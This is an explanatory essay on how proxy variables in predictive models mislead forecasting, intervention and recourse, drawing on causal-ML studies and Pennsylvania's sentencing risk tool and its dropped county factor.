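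The physicians suggested that patients with more diagnoses see their doctors more often, and that those doctors had probably recommended ways to prevent diabetes. The extra diagnoses would then be a proxy for medical attention. The researchers checked this in records from 375 other providers. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no visits in the past year had diabetes more often than those with one visit, and the rate rose again beyond one visit. This fits the physicians' explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who have stayed away for a year may also come back only when they have symptoms.

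The tree was a stand-in for the forest, so it could have misled the physicians as the stand-ins misled the law students. The researchers checked for this by confirming that the pattern was in the data. A simpler summary of the forest would not have shown the pattern. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with diabetes among all patients (0.008) but a negative one in this group (−0.098), and none of the variables in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential. The physicians could find the problem because the tree showed which patients were affected.

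The researchers had less success with a tree for another provider, which predicted a higher risk for younger patients within one group. They thought high cholesterol at a young age might be a sign of more serious disease, or that doctors might push older patients harder to take preventive measures. They could not tell whether the disease or the care explained the pattern. Experts can think of plausible causes for a pattern as well as objections to it.

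### What a reader has to know to notice a proxy

Asthma and nail infections attracted attention because they seemed to protect people. A physician can tell that this is strange just by knowing whether a variable should raise or lower the risk. A proxy that shifts the risk in the expected direction does not look strange. Paralysis at the top of the stroke list looks reasonable to a doctor, although it is only a sign of earlier disease. "Poor college, late repayment" sounded reasonable to some of the loan reviewers, and "North district, missed court date" may sound as reasonable to a judge who already thinks of the North as a troubled area.

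To question a proxy of this kind, a reader has to know what else the variable is correlated with. Many of the loan reviewers recognised the bias once they knew which colleges were for women. The physicians drew on their knowledge of how diagnoses get into patients' records. A general reminder that correlation is not causation may stop people from giving bad advice, as it did with Tom's office plant, but it does not show them which variable to doubt or what that variable might be a proxy for.

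For Daniel's tree, the useful facts would be about shift work, buses or the clerks' habits rather than law or statistics. A judge may understand decision trees perfectly and know none of these facts, but a court clerk, a defence lawyer who grew up in the North or Daniel himself may know the relevant one.

A person who knows enough to spot a problem also needs a reason to look for one. Anyone can see that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, but people busy estimating prices often needed a message to prompt them to use that knowledge. The physicians could see the whole tree, and the researchers wanted their criticisms. A judge with a tree, a case file and a full day of hearings is probably more like the people pricing apartments.

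## What goes wrong when conditions change or someone acts on the rule

If a judge overlooks a proxy in the tree, the harm depends on what the court uses the tree for. The proxy can work well for forecasting missed court dates while conditions stay the same, but fail when the court wants to forecast them after something has changed or choose an action that would prevent them.

Dillon and colleagues make a similar distinction in their simulated subscription company. The finance team can use the model to estimate future revenue, because customers who report many bugs do renew more often. A second team that wants to keep more customers can't use the model to decide what to change, because that would mean adding bugs to increase renewals.

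### One tree, three uses

In the original East and West court, the one-split tree scores people by their district's rate of missed dates, 52% in East and 28% in West. If nothing changes, a clerk planning for 500 defendants from each district can expect about 260 missed dates from East and 140 from West.

But the scores are already wrong for many individuals. A fifth of East residents have stable housing, so their true risk (the rate among people with the same housing status) is 20%, but their score is 52%. A fifth of West residents have unstable housing and a true risk of 60%, but their score is 28%. The clerk's totals are correct because the errors cancel within each district.

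Now suppose the city finds stable housing for everyone in East. The share of East residents who miss court falls to 20%, but until someone retrains the tree, it still scores them at 52% and predicts that they will all miss court. It is now right for 20% of people in East and 72% in West, so its overall accuracy falls from 62% to 46%. Predicting that everyone will appear would be right 76% of the time. A tree that split on true housing would have improved from 70% to 78% accuracy, because the programme did not change the relationship between housing and missed dates.

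A much smaller change can make the district tree less accurate than predicting that everyone will appear. This happens once the share of East residents with unstable housing falls from 80% to below 75%, because most East residents then appear in court. Retraining would fix this after enough new records came in. But a court that jailed everyone with a high score would never find out that most of them would now appear if released.

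The tree is also a poor guide to what anyone should do about missed dates. The table shows how some changes would affect two East residents, assuming that people end up in East because their housing is unstable. Under that assumption, moving does not in itself make anyone's housing better or worse.

| Defendant | Tree's score | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, with unstable housing in East | 52% | 60% |
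| Ana, if she moves to West and her housing is still unstable | 28% | 60% |
| Ana, if she gets stable housing in East | 52% | 20% |
| Ben, with stable housing in East | 52% | 20% |
| Ben, if he gives up his home for a friend's sofa in West | 28% | 60% |

Ana can improve her score by moving to West, but the move doesn't make her more likely to appear. Stable housing does make her much more likely to appear, yet her score stays no better. Ben can cut his score almost in half by doing something that triples his risk.

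The court can still use district to decide whom to help, if it already knows what kind of help works. Suppose it has 500 places in a housing programme for 1,000 defendants. Offering them to East residents would reach 400 people with unstable housing, compared with 250 if it chose at random. But the court would have to learn from a source other than the tree that housing is the problem.

### A model that passes its test and fails a what-if question

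In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, David Zapata Gonzalez measured the gap between how well several kinds of readable model forecast and how well they guide action. His main example is a simulated factory. Each record gives a production batch's size, material, productivity index, number of workers and energy use. Batch size affects both the number of workers and the energy used. The number of workers has no effect on energy use and predicts it only as a proxy for batch size.

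He trained six types of model on 8,000 batches to predict energy use. Three were readable: a linear regression, a generalised additive model (which adds up a separate curve for each variable) and symbolic regression (which searches for a short equation). The others were a neural network and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. One version of each model could use all the variables, and another followed the correct causal diagram, so it could predict energy only from batch size and productivity.

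He then tested the models on 8,000 new batches and used them to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The simulation supplied the correct answers. The table gives each readable model's total error as a percentage of the total energy used.

| Model | Variables it could use | Error on new batches | Error on the what-if question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | All | 0.75% | 42.4% |
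| Symbolic regression | Direct causes | 0.14% | 0.34% |
| Additive model | All | 0.22% | 10.2% |
| Additive model | Direct causes | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| Linear regression | All | 0.74% | 41.5% |
| Linear regression | Direct causes | 9.5% | 6.2% |

Every readable model that could use all the variables had an error below 1% on new batches, so an analyst who ran only the usual test would have been satisfied with any of them. The same models were off by 10% to 42% on the what-if question. The equation from symbolic regression contained productivity and the number of workers but not batch size, so setting the batch size to 300 could not change its predictions. A manager could read the whole equation and conclude that staffing determines how much energy the factory uses.

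The black-box models were no safer. The neural network with all the variables had an error of 2.0% on new batches and 42.3% on the what-if question. Among the models with all the variables, the random forest did best on the what-if question, with an error of 8.7%, but even the linear regression with only direct causes beat it. A forecaster might still want the proxy, because the linear regression's error on new batches was 0.74% with all the variables and 9.5% with only direct causes. This is probably because a straight line fits the true relationship badly and the number of workers helped to make up for that.

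The comparison gives the causal models an advantage. They had the correct diagram, which a real factory would not have. They also updated the other variables that depend on batch size, while the ordinary models changed only the batch size, so some of the gap comes from how the study tested the ordinary models.

On four benchmark datasets, the gap was smaller and every model did badly on the what-if questions. The additive model's median error on those questions was 112% with all the variables and 105% with the causal diagram, compared with 24% and 25% in the ordinary test. None of the readable models was a tree or a rule list, but the equation's problem would carry over to them, since a tree that never splits on batch size can't respond to a change in batch size either.

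### When people act on their own scores

Defendants, borrowers and job applicants have reasons to act on a rule too, if they know what it is. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe this mathematically. A person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where f is the score (higher is better here) and c is what the change costs the person. If the average outcome Y is better after everyone has responded than it was before, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

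Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company will get better programmers. But if good programmers simply tend to contribute more, it will get more contributions without any gain in skill. The company's past records could look identical in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for reliably designing rules that encourage improvement would also have to work out which variables cause which.

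It would be natural to conclude that a rule based on a proxy always encourages gaming, but they show that this is wrong. Suppose a charity offers secure flats and most of them are in West. For many East residents, the easiest way to get a West address is then to take a flat that also makes them more likely to appear in court. In a numerical version of their example, a cause X raises the outcome Y, which raises a proxy Z, and the score uses only Z. Changing X by a and Z by b costs

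a²/2 − ab + b².

The term −ab makes the two changes easier to make together. Someone who changes only Z does best with b = 1/2, for a net gain of 1/4. Someone who raises both by 1 gains 1/2, so people do that, and the outcome improves by 1. Without the charity's flats, or something like them, the easiest way to get a West address may be to sleep on a friend's sofa.

Many researchers want institutions to offer rejected applicants "recourse", meaning advice on what they could change to get a better decision. Standard recourse looks for the easiest change that would reverse the model's prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that this can amount to advice on fooling the model. In their main example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. In the simulated data,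 the model relies so heavily on symptoms that it clears anyone without them, vaccinated or not. The easiest way for a rejected visitor to get in is therefore to suppress the symptoms, for instance with cough drops. The model is right about roughly 95% of rejected visitors before they follow this advice and about 5% afterwards.

König and colleagues propose targeting the real outcome, Y, instead of the prediction, Ŷ. Existing causal methods find the action that takes the least effort while making P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)) high enough. Their method uses P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) instead, so it recommends changing only causes of the outcome. They compared the two approaches, along with ordinary counterfactual explanations, on simulated people for whom the causes were known. In one dataset, an employer predicts whether programmers have senior-level skills. Degrees and experience cause skill, and activity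 on the code-sharing site GitHub is an effect of it. The other dataset is a larger version of the Covid example. The table shows the results when the causal methods were set to a 95% chance of success.

| Data and type of advice | Accepted by the model | Outcome really improved | Accepted by a similar model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming skill** | | | | |
| Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 76% | 1.3 |
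| Causal, aimed at the prediction | 100% | 0% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Causal, aimed at the outcome | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| **Covid** | | | | |
| Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Causal, aimed at the prediction | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Causal, aimed at the outcome | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

In the skill data, the advice aimed at the prediction was to tune a GitHub profile, and the advice aimed at the outcome was to get a degree or more experience. Following the second kind was about a hundred times as demanding, on a scale the researchers chose, so an applicant who only wants the job might well prefer the first. But when the researchers refitted the model to the same data with similar accuracy, the new version rejected between a quarter and a third of the people who had followed the GitHub advice. This did not happen in the Covid data, so switching to a similarly accurate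 model doesn't always undo the benefit.

Advice can fail even when a model uses no proxies. In another simulated dataset, every input was a cause of the outcome, yet standard advice led to real improvement for fewer than half of the people who followed it. The advice aimed to get people just past the model's 50% cut-off, where the chance of real improvement is still only about 50%.

People who follow advice about a proxy can also weaken it as a predictor. Suppose half of the East residents with unstable housing get West addresses, but their housing remains unstable. West's rate of missed dates rises from 28% to 37%. Once the court retrains its tree, the people who moved to get a score of 28% get a score of 37% instead, as do people who have always lived in West. If the court released only defendants with scores below 30%, it would now release nobody.

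König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, tested this effect with a model of college admissions based on real grades. When they retrained the model on data that included people who had followed standard advice, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not change for people who had followed advice aimed at improving the outcome. The researchers had set up the test so that changing an effect of the outcome took less effort than changing a cause, which is when gaming is most tempting.

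Even advice to change a cause can backfire if the model uses proxies to decide who gets the advice. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified. The applicants whom the model rejects have no degree and no GitHub activity, and they tend to work less well on their own. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up 20% of the training data, fewer than half of the applicants with degrees are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

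Courts still have reason to disclose the proxy to the people they score. In their earlier paper, König and colleagues distinguish advice on how to improve from grounds for contesting a decision. "You would have had a lower score in West" is bad advice for Ana, but her lawyer needs to know it to challenge the score. Advice on how to improve requires causal knowledge that courts and employers rarely have, and most of the evidence for such advice comes from simulations. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, concede that research on how people respond to scoring rules is still far from usable in real social settings.

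### Do models of causes forecast better in new places?

If proxies fail when conditions change, it seems that a model using only causes should forecast better in a new place. A theorem supports this when the data include every direct cause of the outcome and the new place differs only in the values of the inputs, not in how the causes produce the outcome. Under those conditions, the model based on the causes has the smallest worst-case error, however much the inputs change.

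In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, and the causal models did worse. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on a different group. They sorted the variables by their relationship to the outcome, using published research and a doctor's advice. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted 4 of the 25 variables as clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They called another 13, such as obesity and diet, "arguably causal", often because diabetes might affect them too. Six more, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes affects them.

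In a study of 42,000 trained models, the ones that used all the variables were the most accurate in every task, on both familiar and new groups, allowing for statistical error. They also often lost less accuracy when applied to a new group. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks included anti-causal variables, which are affected by the outcome, and in all five, adding these to the causal variables improved predictions for new groups.

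Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may have put some variables in the wrong category, so they trained another 468,000 models to see whether this mattered. Dropping or adding single variables hardly changed the results, and neither did trying 500 random sets of variables for each task. The one exception was a task that involved predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Those predictions improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested, even though that skill is clearly a cause of whether students answer correctly.

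The same thing can happen in the East and West court. A tree limited to the error-prone housing field predicts that everyone will appear, like many of Nastl and Hardt's causal models, and is right 60% of the time. Adding the district raises that to 63.8%. In the original court, 80% of people in the eastern district had unstable housing. If the court applied both trees in a city where that share was lower, the tree with the district would still be more accurate as long as the share was above about 56%. If the share were zero, it would be right 67% of the time and the other tree 76%. Because the district makes up for a badly recorded cause, including it makes the tree less accurate only after a large change.

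Later papers offer similar explanations. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to hidden causes that affect both the recorded variables and the outcome, and whose distribution differs between places. The theorem does not apply then, because the data lack some of the causes. The paper shows that variables which carry information about the hidden causes can improve forecasts in new places, even if they are not causes themselves. For housing, the district is one such variable.

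Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had lost by the most. Many of the variables that Nastl and Hardt had labelled as causes, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many of the non-causal variables had very stable ones. The researchers conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden causes were at work, so the tasks did not meet the theorem's conditions.

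They also ran a small simulation with one causal variable and several non-causal ones. When the non-causal relationships stayed the same, the model with all the variables won. When those relationships reversed, the causal model won. (Their equation calculates the outcome partly from the variables they call non-causal, so it really shows the danger of any unstable relationship, whether or not a proxy is involved.)

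This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the practical claim is right. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. If careful researchers can't pick out stable causes in 16 well-studied datasets, a court probably can't either. The same cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California.

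Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge does help a forecaster who has a lot of data from an old setting and a little from the new one. In their linear models, the forecaster starts with several candidate sets of variables whose relationship with the outcome may have stayed the same. The new data have to reveal which candidate is best, and this works only if the best one beats the others by a margin of roughly

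log(number of candidates) / (number of new cases).

With smaller margins, no method can reliably get the benefit. Large changes between settings tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large change. A model limited to causes can also be too cautious. A forecaster who predicts skin cancer only from its causes ignores the symptoms, even if one of them is just as informative in the new population.

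These studies all measure how well a model predicts outcomes for people it has not seen. Nobody in Nastl and Hardt's tasks set a variable to a new value and observed what happened. High blood pressure may help to identify people with diabetes in a new population, but if it is only an effect of diabetes, lowering it will not prevent the disease. Nastl and Hardt also say that causal methods may do better than in their own tests on one forecasting problem, predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital. Those patients would not get the hospital treatment that made asthma look safe.

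## The county factor in Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

Pennsylvania spent ten years producing a points scale for its judges. An early draft added a point for living in an urban county, a location indicator much like the district in Daniel's tree. The state later dropped the point because critics saw it as a proxy for race, but dropping it didn't explain why living in an urban county had been predictive.

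### The mandate and the first draft

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature passed reforms to shrink an overcrowded prison system. One required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument for nearly every criminal court. The law defines such an instrument as a worksheet of "factors that are relevant in predicting recidivism", so a factor could qualify without being a cause of recidivism. Recidivism means reoffending, but the Commission could only count reoffending that reached official records.

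According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.2*, the Commission used records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It tested each factor separately for a relationship with recidivism, then used logistic regression to find which factors still predicted recidivism with the others held constant.

*The New Science of Sentencing* (The Marshall Project, 2015) applies a draft of the tool to Milton Fosque, a 58-year-old Philadelphian with three arrests for drunk driving in four years. He would have received four points for his arrests, one for being male and one for living in an urban county, for a total of six out of a possible 13, or moderate risk. The judge would have seen a chart showing a 49% recidivism rate for people who fit this description. Fosque, who had been sober since 2012, put his own chance of reoffending at zero.

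If Fosque had moved to a rural county, his score would have fallen to 5. Whether the move would also have made him less likely to reoffend depends on what the county point was a proxy for.

The Commission took all its information from databases rather than interviews, which let prosecutors and defence lawyers check every entry. But it left the scale with no direct measure of a person's current job, drug use or family life. If any of these affects reoffending and differs between cities and the countryside, the county could have been a proxy for it.

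### What the county could have stood for

The table lists four possible explanations for the county point. The last two columns show what would happen if someone like Fosque moved to a rural county and only that row's explanation were true.

| Why urban residents have more recorded recidivism | Would he reoffend less after moving? | Would he have less recorded recidivism? |
|---|---|---|
| Urban police detect more of the offences | No | Yes |
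| Urban courts or parole officers act on more violations | No | Yes |
| Residents have money or addiction problems that they would take with them | No | No |
| Jobs and treatment are harder to find in the city | Yes | Yes |

Some evidence supports the policing explanation. In The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, the legal researcher Asli Bashir writes that Philadelphia and Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have high concentrations of police. Many rural counties have no full-time force of their own and rely on the state police, who do not enforce local ordinances. Bradley Bridge, a public defender in Philadelphia, told The Marshall Project that heavy policing made residents of some neighbourhoods more likely to be arrested, whether or not they had committed more crimes.

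The Commission's measure of recidivism also depended partly on what officials did. The risk scales in the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) relied on arrest records, and the Commission was still working to remove arrests that minor courts had dismissed. A 2018 version also counted people who returned to state prison for a "technical violation", which means breaking a rule of their release. How often people return for this reason depends partly on how closely officers supervise them.

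The county factor was also a proxy for race in the lawyers' sense, because Black Pennsylvanians are much more likely than others to live in the two urban hubs. Bashir reports that in 2019 they made up about 12% of the state's residents and 46% of its prisoners. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that opposed the tool, told the Commission that recidivism rates reflected differences in how officials treat people, "not racial differences in criminal activity". Bashir also blames uneven policing for much of the disparity, but thinks it is impossible to know how much it contributes to the disparities in the records. This caution seems right, because court files don't include offences that police never detected.

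If policing were the whole explanation, the county point would be misleading about behaviour. Suppose an urban and a rural county each sentence 1,000 people. In each county, half are persistent offenders and the other half commit no other offence. In the urban county, a persistent offender has a 50% chance of having an earlier conviction and, independently, a 50% chance of a new one within three years. In the rural county, both chances are 25%.

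| | Urban county | Rural county |
|---|---|---|
| **People with no earlier conviction** | 750 | 875 |
| Persistent offenders among them | 250 (33%) | 375 (43%) |
| Reconvicted within three years | 125 (17%) | 94 (11%) |
| **People with an earlier conviction** | 250 | 125 |
| Persistent offenders among them | 250 (100%) | 125 (100%) |
| Reconvicted within three years | 125 (50%) | 31 (25%) |

A model trained on these records would rate urban residents as higher risk, whether or not they had an earlier conviction. But among people with no earlier conviction, urban residents are *less* likely to be persistent offenders, because urban police have already caught more of the persistent ones. A judge who took the county point as a sign of worse behaviour would have it backwards. Pennsylvania may not resemble this example, and city life may also lead some people to offend more.

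### Why the Commission dropped the county

The Commission chose factors for statistical reasons. Its executive director, Mark Bergstrom, told The Marshall Project that the legislature had already decided courts would use a risk assessment, and that his job was to work out what form it would take. Supporters of such tools argued that they predict better than unaided experts and put on paper what officials had previously kept in their heads. Critics objected that a factor could predict crime and still be an unfair basis for a sentence. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, had warned that basing sentences on factors such as a defendant's neighbourhood could worsen unjust disparities.

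The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing lists two reports from 2015 on the effect of removing demographic factors, one of which covers age, gender and county. By April 2018, the tool no longer used county. The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) uses seven factors: age, gender, the number of prior convictions, the types of offence in those convictions, the type of the current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. Prior arrests no longer added points to the score, although the Commission had found that they predicted recidivism better than prior convictions did.

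The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* gives the official reason for excluding county, "which many commentators viewed as a proxy for race". The section also excludes race itself. The Commission was therefore responding to an objection about a protected group, and it did not need to decide whether county reflected policing, poverty or anything else. The rule does not explain why county had predicted recidivism or state how much accuracy, if any, the tool lost without it.

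Being male also adds one point. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) reports that 35% of men and 26% of women reoffended. Removing the point for being male hardly changed the tool's overall accuracy, but the share of women it classified as low risk fell from 30.5% to 17.3%, and the share it classified as high risk rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. The Commission kept the point for this reason. Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania had objected that the point unconstitutionally discriminated against men, according to WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018).

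As with the near-tied trees, overall accuracy hides these changes, so it would be a poor test of the county factor too.

Public scrutiny of a readable scale did work here. The Commission published five proposals and held 19 hearings. Critics could object to the county point because they could see it, much as the law students objected to race and gender in the bail model. The debate was about whether the factor was acceptable, which could be settled without finding out what it measured.

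### From rearrest to reconviction

The 2018 proposal still counted a rearrest as recidivism. The adopted rule counts a rearrest within three years only if it leads to a conviction, and it no longer counts technical violations. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that the Commission moved from rearrest to reconviction after witnesses argued that arrests were a poor measure of crime and skewed by racial profiling.

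This change removes arrests that don't hold up in court, but it can't add offences that the police missed. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods with equal offending, 10% of residents in one and 5% in the other were arrested. If 80% of arrests in each place led to a conviction, the conviction rates would be 8% and 4%, and the first neighbourhood would still look twice as risky. If courts rejected more of the arrests from the first neighbourhood, so that only 40% led to a conviction, both rates would be 4%. So the new definition helps if heavy policing produces many weak cases, but does little if it mainly catches more of the people who have offended.

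### What removing the county achieved

Fosque and everyone else in an urban county would have lost a point. (The adopted tool would not have scored his case, because it excludes cases in which drunk driving is the most serious offence.) But a conviction record can carry some of the same information as a county, since it also depends on how many offences the police detect.

In the example of the two invented counties, a model that includes the county predicts an average risk of 25% for urban residents and 12.5% for rural residents, which matches their reconviction rates. Without the county, the model can use only earlier convictions, and it predicts a risk of about 42% for anyone who has one and about 13% for everyone else. The averages are then 20.5% and 17%, so the gap shrinks from 12.5 percentage points to 3.5. Removing the county was worthwhile, but urban residents are still twice as likely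 to get the higher score, even though half of the people in each county are persistent offenders.

The Commission checked the tool for racial bias. According to the Pennsylvania Code, the tool's accuracy is similar across races, and where it differs, it "favours" Black defendants by underestimating their risk. This is reassuring if the same behaviour is equally likely to lead to reconviction everywhere. In the invented counties, the model without the county also appears to favour urban residents, because it gives them an average risk of 20.5%, while 25% of them are reconvicted. But it still scores them higher than rural residents who behave the same way. The Commission's finding doesn't show that this happened in Pennsylvania, but a check against reconvictions could not have ruled it out.

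Age also stayed in the tool, and it carries much more weight than the county did. Pruss reports that people under 21 receive five points on a scale that runs to 18, while people over 49 receive none. Two of the judges she interviewed thought age was an unfair indicator because police are more likely to stop members of minorities when they are young.

The tool could still separate people by risk without using their county. In 2019 the Commission published results for 45,852 people, divided almost equally into a lower-risk and a higher-risk group. About 15% of the lower-risk group reoffended, compared with 52% of the higher-risk group. Predicting that everyone in the higher-risk group would reoffend, and nobody in the lower-risk group, would have been right 68% of the time. Predicting that nobody in either group would reoffend would have been right 66% of the time. Vogt (2020), in *Coin Toss*,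 reported that the final tool would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin. A coin is too easy a standard when only a third of people reoffend, but the tool was designed to find people with unusually high or low risk, so its ability to rank people matters more than how often it is right.

Location could also re-enter sentencing through county assessments. For people at either extreme, the tool recommends that the judge seek more information, often from a county probation office. Nyssa Taylor has objected that Pennsylvania counties rely on data correlated with race, including zip codes. In the adopted rule, the Commission disavows using county tools at sentencing if they include fixed factors it rejected. But if a county assessment does use zip codes, a judge who follows the recommendation may receive a more precise indicator of location than the one the Commission removed.

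### What the judges saw

Under the 2018 proposal, judges would have received a risk summary listing the factors, the points and the defendant's risk category, and would have had to state the category in open court. Bergstrom explained in WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* that advocates feared a label could have too much influence on the sentence. The Pennsylvania Bar Association, which wanted the tool rejected, suggested that judges need not see the risk assessment at all. The Commission agreed to stop preparing the summary.

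CBS News' *New Risk-Analysis Approved For Use By Pennsylvania Judges* reported that the Commission approved the final version in September 2019 by seven votes to two. Courts began using it on 1 July 2020. The sentencing form now shows "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between.

This notice lists no factors, so it can't lead a judge to think that living in Philadelphia makes people reoffend, but it also gives the judge nothing to check against the person in court. The formula is public, so a defence lawyer could work out the score by hand, but the form doesn't show the calculation.

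A judge could still misread the notice. One judge told Pruss that people know it comes from "the risk tool", so the words might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is. That concern would usually be mistaken. The Pennsylvania Code puts about 18% of defendants in the low-risk category and 4% in the high-risk category, so roughly four out of five notices should be for low-risk defendants.

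Most judges seem to have ignored the tool. Pruss interviewed 15 judges from five counties, along with probation officers and Commission staff. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a pre-sentence report, which describes the offence and the defendant's background. Several did not know where the notice appeared on the form. One could not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

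The judges' most common reason for ignoring the tool was that it did not help them. They already had settled habits about when to order a pre-sentence report, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Concerns about bias usually came second. More than half wanted different information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending or how the tool had arrived at its result ("Show me the math"). No version of the tool could have shown the effect of a sentence on reoffending, which is a causal question, but the cancelled summary would have partly explained how the tool reached its result.

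Pruss contacted 86 judges to get these 15 interviews, and she has taken part in campaigns against this kind of technology. Still, judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about such tools than their colleagues, so the sample may overstate how much judges use it. The Commission's 2021 analysis also found that judges were ordering pre-sentence reports no more often than before and that the tool had not affected sentencing.

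The interviews can't show whether judges would have misread the county point, because it was no longer in the tool when the tool reached them. They do show that a model can have simple, published rules and still not be usefully readable to the people who receive its results.

The Pennsylvania Code requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to publish information on the tool's racial impact after its first year and to re-validate the tool every three years. Re-validations were therefore due in 2023 and 2026. As of September 2026, the Commission's risk assessment page listed no research on the tool later than 2019. The legislature's mandate is still in the Pennsylvania Statutes.

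## What counts as an adequate reason in court and in lending

The Pennsylvania judges who asked how different sentences affect reoffending wanted more than a prediction. A judge may need to know how likely someone is to reoffend or miss court (*prediction*), what would make that less likely (*prevention*), and how far the person is at fault for what they did (*blame*). A proxy can help with prediction but be useless for prevention and blame.

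### Prediction, prevention and blame

The table shows how five facts about a defendant like Daniel might bear on each question.

| Fact | Prediction | Prevention | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the North district (in the shift-work story) | More likely to miss court | Moving would not help | No bearing |
| Has insecure shift work | More likely to miss court | A hearing outside working hours might help | Lower, if he could not get away |
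| Is 19 | More likely to be arrested again | Nobody can change his age | Usually lower |
| Is poor | Often more likely to be arrested again | Money or housing might help, if poverty is a cause | Perhaps lower |
| Has missed an earlier date | More likely to miss court | A reminder might help, if he forgot | Higher, if he chose to stay away |

The last column follows common moral views, and people disagree about parts of it, especially poverty.

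A defendant's youth can raise his predicted risk of arrest and also make him less to blame. The short rule list from Broward County predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. But *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* notes that courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason to hold people less responsible. Young men may act on impulse more than older men do, which would make them both more likely to offend again and less to blame for what they have already done. A judge who gave longer prison sentences for more risk points would then punish a 19-year-old for the immaturity that makes him less culpable.

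Judges in Virginia faced this conflict when the state gave them a risk tool for sentencing. They became relatively harsher towards young people, but much less so than the tool's recommendations implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the biggest effect of always following the tool would have been a higher relative rate of incarceration for defendants under 23. Judges who departed from the tool may have been ignoring good evidence about risk, or they may have been considering how much the defendants were to blame. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the Virginia results to support the view that proxies make it harder to pursue several aims of sentencing at once.

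### How a risk score changed what poverty meant to judges

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested whether risk information changes how judges treat poorer defendants. They randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to read one of four versions of a drug case and choose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Some versions included the same risk information for both men, which put their risk at moderate to high. The percentages in the table come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes them from the paper.

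| Chance that a judge chose jail or prison | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |
| Change | +15.4 points | −15.1 points |

If the four groups were equally large, the overall incarceration rate was about 53% with or without the risk information. A court system that monitored only this rate would have concluded that the information made no difference.

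Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges first saw poverty as a misfortune that partly excused the offence, but came to see it as a sign of danger once the risk information directed their attention to future crime. This is plausible, but the sentences alone don't show what the judges were thinking. The reversal itself is fairly well supported, because the combined change is 30.5 points and its typical sampling error, with about 85 judges per group, is about 11 points. The separate changes for the poorer and the more affluent man are less certain.

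The researchers deliberately chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or prison, so the effect is probably smaller where judges have less discretion. They also warn that it may be weaker in real courtrooms, where judges know more about each case, and may not extend to other offences or low-risk defendants.

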